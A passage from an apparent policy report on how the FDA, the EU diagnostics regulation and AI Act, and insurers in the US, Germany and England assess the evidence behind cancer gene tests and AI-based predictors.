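| Repeatability | Required, including difficult cases | Required across reagent lots, operators, instruments and days, and near the cutoff | Required for each gene or variant, or for a justified selection |
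| Cutoffs | Labelling must explain the output | Reasons for the cutoff, and tests on borderline samples | Quality thresholds and the criteria for classifying a marker |
| Computing steps | Description of training, tuning and test data | No separate requirement | Evidence that the whole data-processing chain is valid |
| Clinical data | Representative patients, with subgroup results | Representative specimens | Representative specimens |
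| Data independent of development | Explicitly required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Treatment interaction | Not relevant to a prognostic claim | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Under the two diagnostic columns, the FDA decides what clinical performance is "appropriate". It can still demand strong evidence in each case, but developers cannot tell from the controls alone how much it will require. When one commenter asked for detailed guidance to accompany the hybridisation order, the FDA declined and pointed companies to the published summaries of past approvals.

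Those summaries describe very different kinds of proof. FDA's *Immunology and Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Nucleic Acid-Based Test Systems* (2025) gives three examples from approvals of gene tests.

Researchers used a test for the BRAF mutation to select melanoma patients for a randomised phase III trial, in which the drug vemurafenib extended survival compared with chemotherapy. This was an enrichment trial, so it enrolled only patients who tested positive.

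The Oncomine test for lung cancer came after the drug trials. Its makers ran it on stored samples from two of those trials and found that response rates were maintained in the patients the test selected. This is a bridging study, the method that McShane and colleagues suggest for a modified predictor. For EGFR mutations, the makers only compared the test's results with those of an approved test.

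Comparing tests in this way is reasonable for a mutation, which is either present or absent, but errors can build up. If a second test agrees with the first on 95% of patients, and a third agrees with the second on 95%, the third may agree with the first on only about 90%, even though each maker met the same standard. The danger is greater for a score with a cutoff, because the disagreements fall among borderline patients. Later makers should therefore check their tests on samples from the original drug trial wherever any remain.

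The third example is the closest to a computational predictor. FoundationFocus CDxBRCA LOH calculates how much of an ovarian tumour's genome has lost one of the two inherited copies, and combines this with the tumour's BRCA mutations. The makers applied it to samples from ARIEL3, a randomised trial comparing the drug rucaparib with placebo. According to the FDA, the analysis was meant to show an interaction between the test result and the treatment. But in its summary, the agency reports only that the drug delayed progression in all patients, including those with positive results, and gives no interaction ratio.

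The FDA approved the test to provide information about the drug's benefit, not to determine who may receive it, because patients with negative results also benefited. The agency was thus willing to consider a retrospective analysis of a randomised trial as support for a claim about treatment benefit. Artera has the same kind of evidence from RTOG 9408, although ARIEL3 was more recent and was designed with the marker in mind.

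Two additions that the FDA has already used or considered elsewhere would strengthen the proposed controls. The first is a requirement for independent validation data, which the FDA stated in a single sentence in its prognostic software order. The second would apply to any test whose label implies that patients who test positive benefit more than those who test negative. For these tests, the controls could require the interaction estimate and its interval, which the rucaparib analysis was supposed to provide.

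### The European diagnostics regulation

The European Union's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation has applied since May 2022 to tests on samples taken from the body, including software that analyses those samples. Software that analyses scans falls under a parallel regulation for medical devices, so a predictor that uses tissue slides and one that uses MRI scans are subject to different rules even if they are meant to predict the same outcome.

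The regulation divides diagnostics into four classes, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Class C includes companion diagnostics and tests for screening, diagnosing or staging cancer, so most cancer predictors are likely to be in it. Under the previous law, makers could certify most diagnostics themselves. Now an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess every class C maker's quality system and technical files. It examines each companion diagnostic and consults a medicines regulator, but for other class C tests it can examine representative products from each group.

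The change is reaching patients slowly. Makers of class C tests already on sale under the old law can keep selling them until the end of 2028 if they applied to a notified body by May 2026 and meet other conditions.

Every maker must carry out a performance evaluation, with a written plan and a report. The evaluation covers scientific validity (whether the thing measured is associated with the disease or condition), analytical performance and clinical performance. The last two correspond to analytical and clinical validation. For software, the plan must identify the databases and other data that the software's decisions rely on, which is a first step towards a provenance record. Makers of class C tests must update the report at least once a year.

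European law does not require proof of clinical utility, on the grounds that a test's benefit lies in giving accurate information and the patient's outcome then depends on the treatments available. This reasoning is fair to the maker of a test for an infection with a known cure, but it is less convincing for a treatment-predictive score, whose only purpose is to change treatment.

Europe has a clearer rule for trials than the United States. If the results of an unapproved test will guide patients' treatment, the study generally needs authorisation from each country where it takes place. A trial that combines a new drug with a new test may therefore need separate approvals under the drug and diagnostics laws. Sponsors complain of delays, and the requirement is a burden in small trials. But it covers university laboratories as well as companies, so the Duke trials would have needed authorisation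 had they run in Europe.

Hospitals can make and use their own tests without a notified body, under conditions that are stricter than CLIA in some respects:

- The hospital must not transfer the test to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- Its laboratory must have a suitable quality system, and the test must meet the regulation's general requirements for safety and performance.
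- It must publish a declaration about the test and review experience from its use.
- From the end of 2030, it must justify why no equivalent test on the market would meet its patients' needs.

The regulation also covers laboratories outside the EU that sell testing services to people inside it. An American company that analyses European patients' samples in its own laboratory cannot rely on the test's US status. At least on paper, this closes the gap through which most American cancer predictors reached the market. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would simplify the regulation and relax the conditions for hospitals' own tests.

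### Data duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules about the data behind high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or diagnostic, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess it. This includes AI predictors in class C but not a hospital's own tool that no notified body reviews, so the in-house exemption can remove a predictor from both notified-body review and the AI Act's data rules.

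Developers of high-risk systems must document where their data came from, why it was originally collected, and how they labelled and cleaned it. They must also look for biases and gaps, and the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Of the laws described here, this one comes closest to requiring a provenance record and a labelling audit, but it doesn't specify how to check the data. A developer could describe its labelling method thoroughly without ever comparing a tumour's DNA with DNA from the patient's blood.

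The Act's terms can mislead readers who know the medical literature. In the Act, "validation data" means the data developers use to tune a system, and "testing data" means the data used to evaluate it independently. A file that meets the Act's requirements for validation data may therefore contain no independent validation in the clinical sense.

The duties were to apply to AI in medical products from 2 August 2027, but an amendment agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. Systems already on sale by then are covered only if their makers later change the design significantly. This gives a company a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major updates, even when a newer version would be better for patients.

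The Commission's December 2025 proposal could weaken the duties further. It would stop the high-risk rules from applying directly to medical devices and diagnostics, and leave the Commission to add AI requirements to the device laws later. Companies argue that notified bodies already examine their data and that two overlapping laws double the paperwork. Their complaint about the overlap is fair, but the diagnostics regulation requires them to state only which data their software relies on, not whether anyone has checked the labels.

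### What payers demand

Insurers and health services often ask whether patients do better when doctors use the test, a question that regulators leave out. Few patients will get a test that nobody reimburses, even though a laboratory can sell it.

In the United States, Medicare pays only for care that is reasonable and necessary. Contractors covering more than half of the states use a programme called MolDX to review molecular tests. A laboratory has to register its test and submit evidence of analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility. For laboratory-developed tests, this review can be the first time anyone outside the company examines the clinical data. It happens after the test has gone on sale, and other insurers may have different rules.

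Medicare also has a national policy for cancer tests that use modern gene sequencing. For patients with advanced cancer who meet its conditions, the policy covers companion diagnostics that the FDA has approved or cleared. Regional contractors decide whether to cover other tests. Because of the move to the 510(k) route, a cleared test can qualify for national coverage with less premarket evidence than an approved test had to provide.

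European payers have sometimes been much stricter than the regulators. Germany's institute for assessing medical evidence concluded in 2016 that the available trials, including MINDACT, did not justify using gene signatures to decide on chemotherapy. It accepted the 21-gene test only after the TAILORx results came out, and in 2019 statutory insurers began to cover the test for certain women with early breast cancer. Other signatures were covered later, although they were already legally on sale in Germany.

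England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence assessed five ways of profiling early breast tumours in 2018. It recommended three, including the 21-gene test, for women at intermediate risk, on condition that the companies gave discounts and shared test data with the national cancer registry. It rejected MammaPrint as poor value for money. It also rejected IHC4+C, a score based on four stained proteins and clinical data, because its analytical validity was uncertain and different laboratories might have given the same tumour different scores.

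More than 20 US states have laws that require many insurers to cover biomarker tests with recognised support, such as an FDA authorisation, a Medicare decision or a listing in national clinical guidelines. Any one of these may be enough. ArteraAI's prostate test was listed in the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines before the FDA authorised it for prognosis. In those states, a guideline committee's opinion can therefore secure payment for a treatment claim that the FDA has not authorised.
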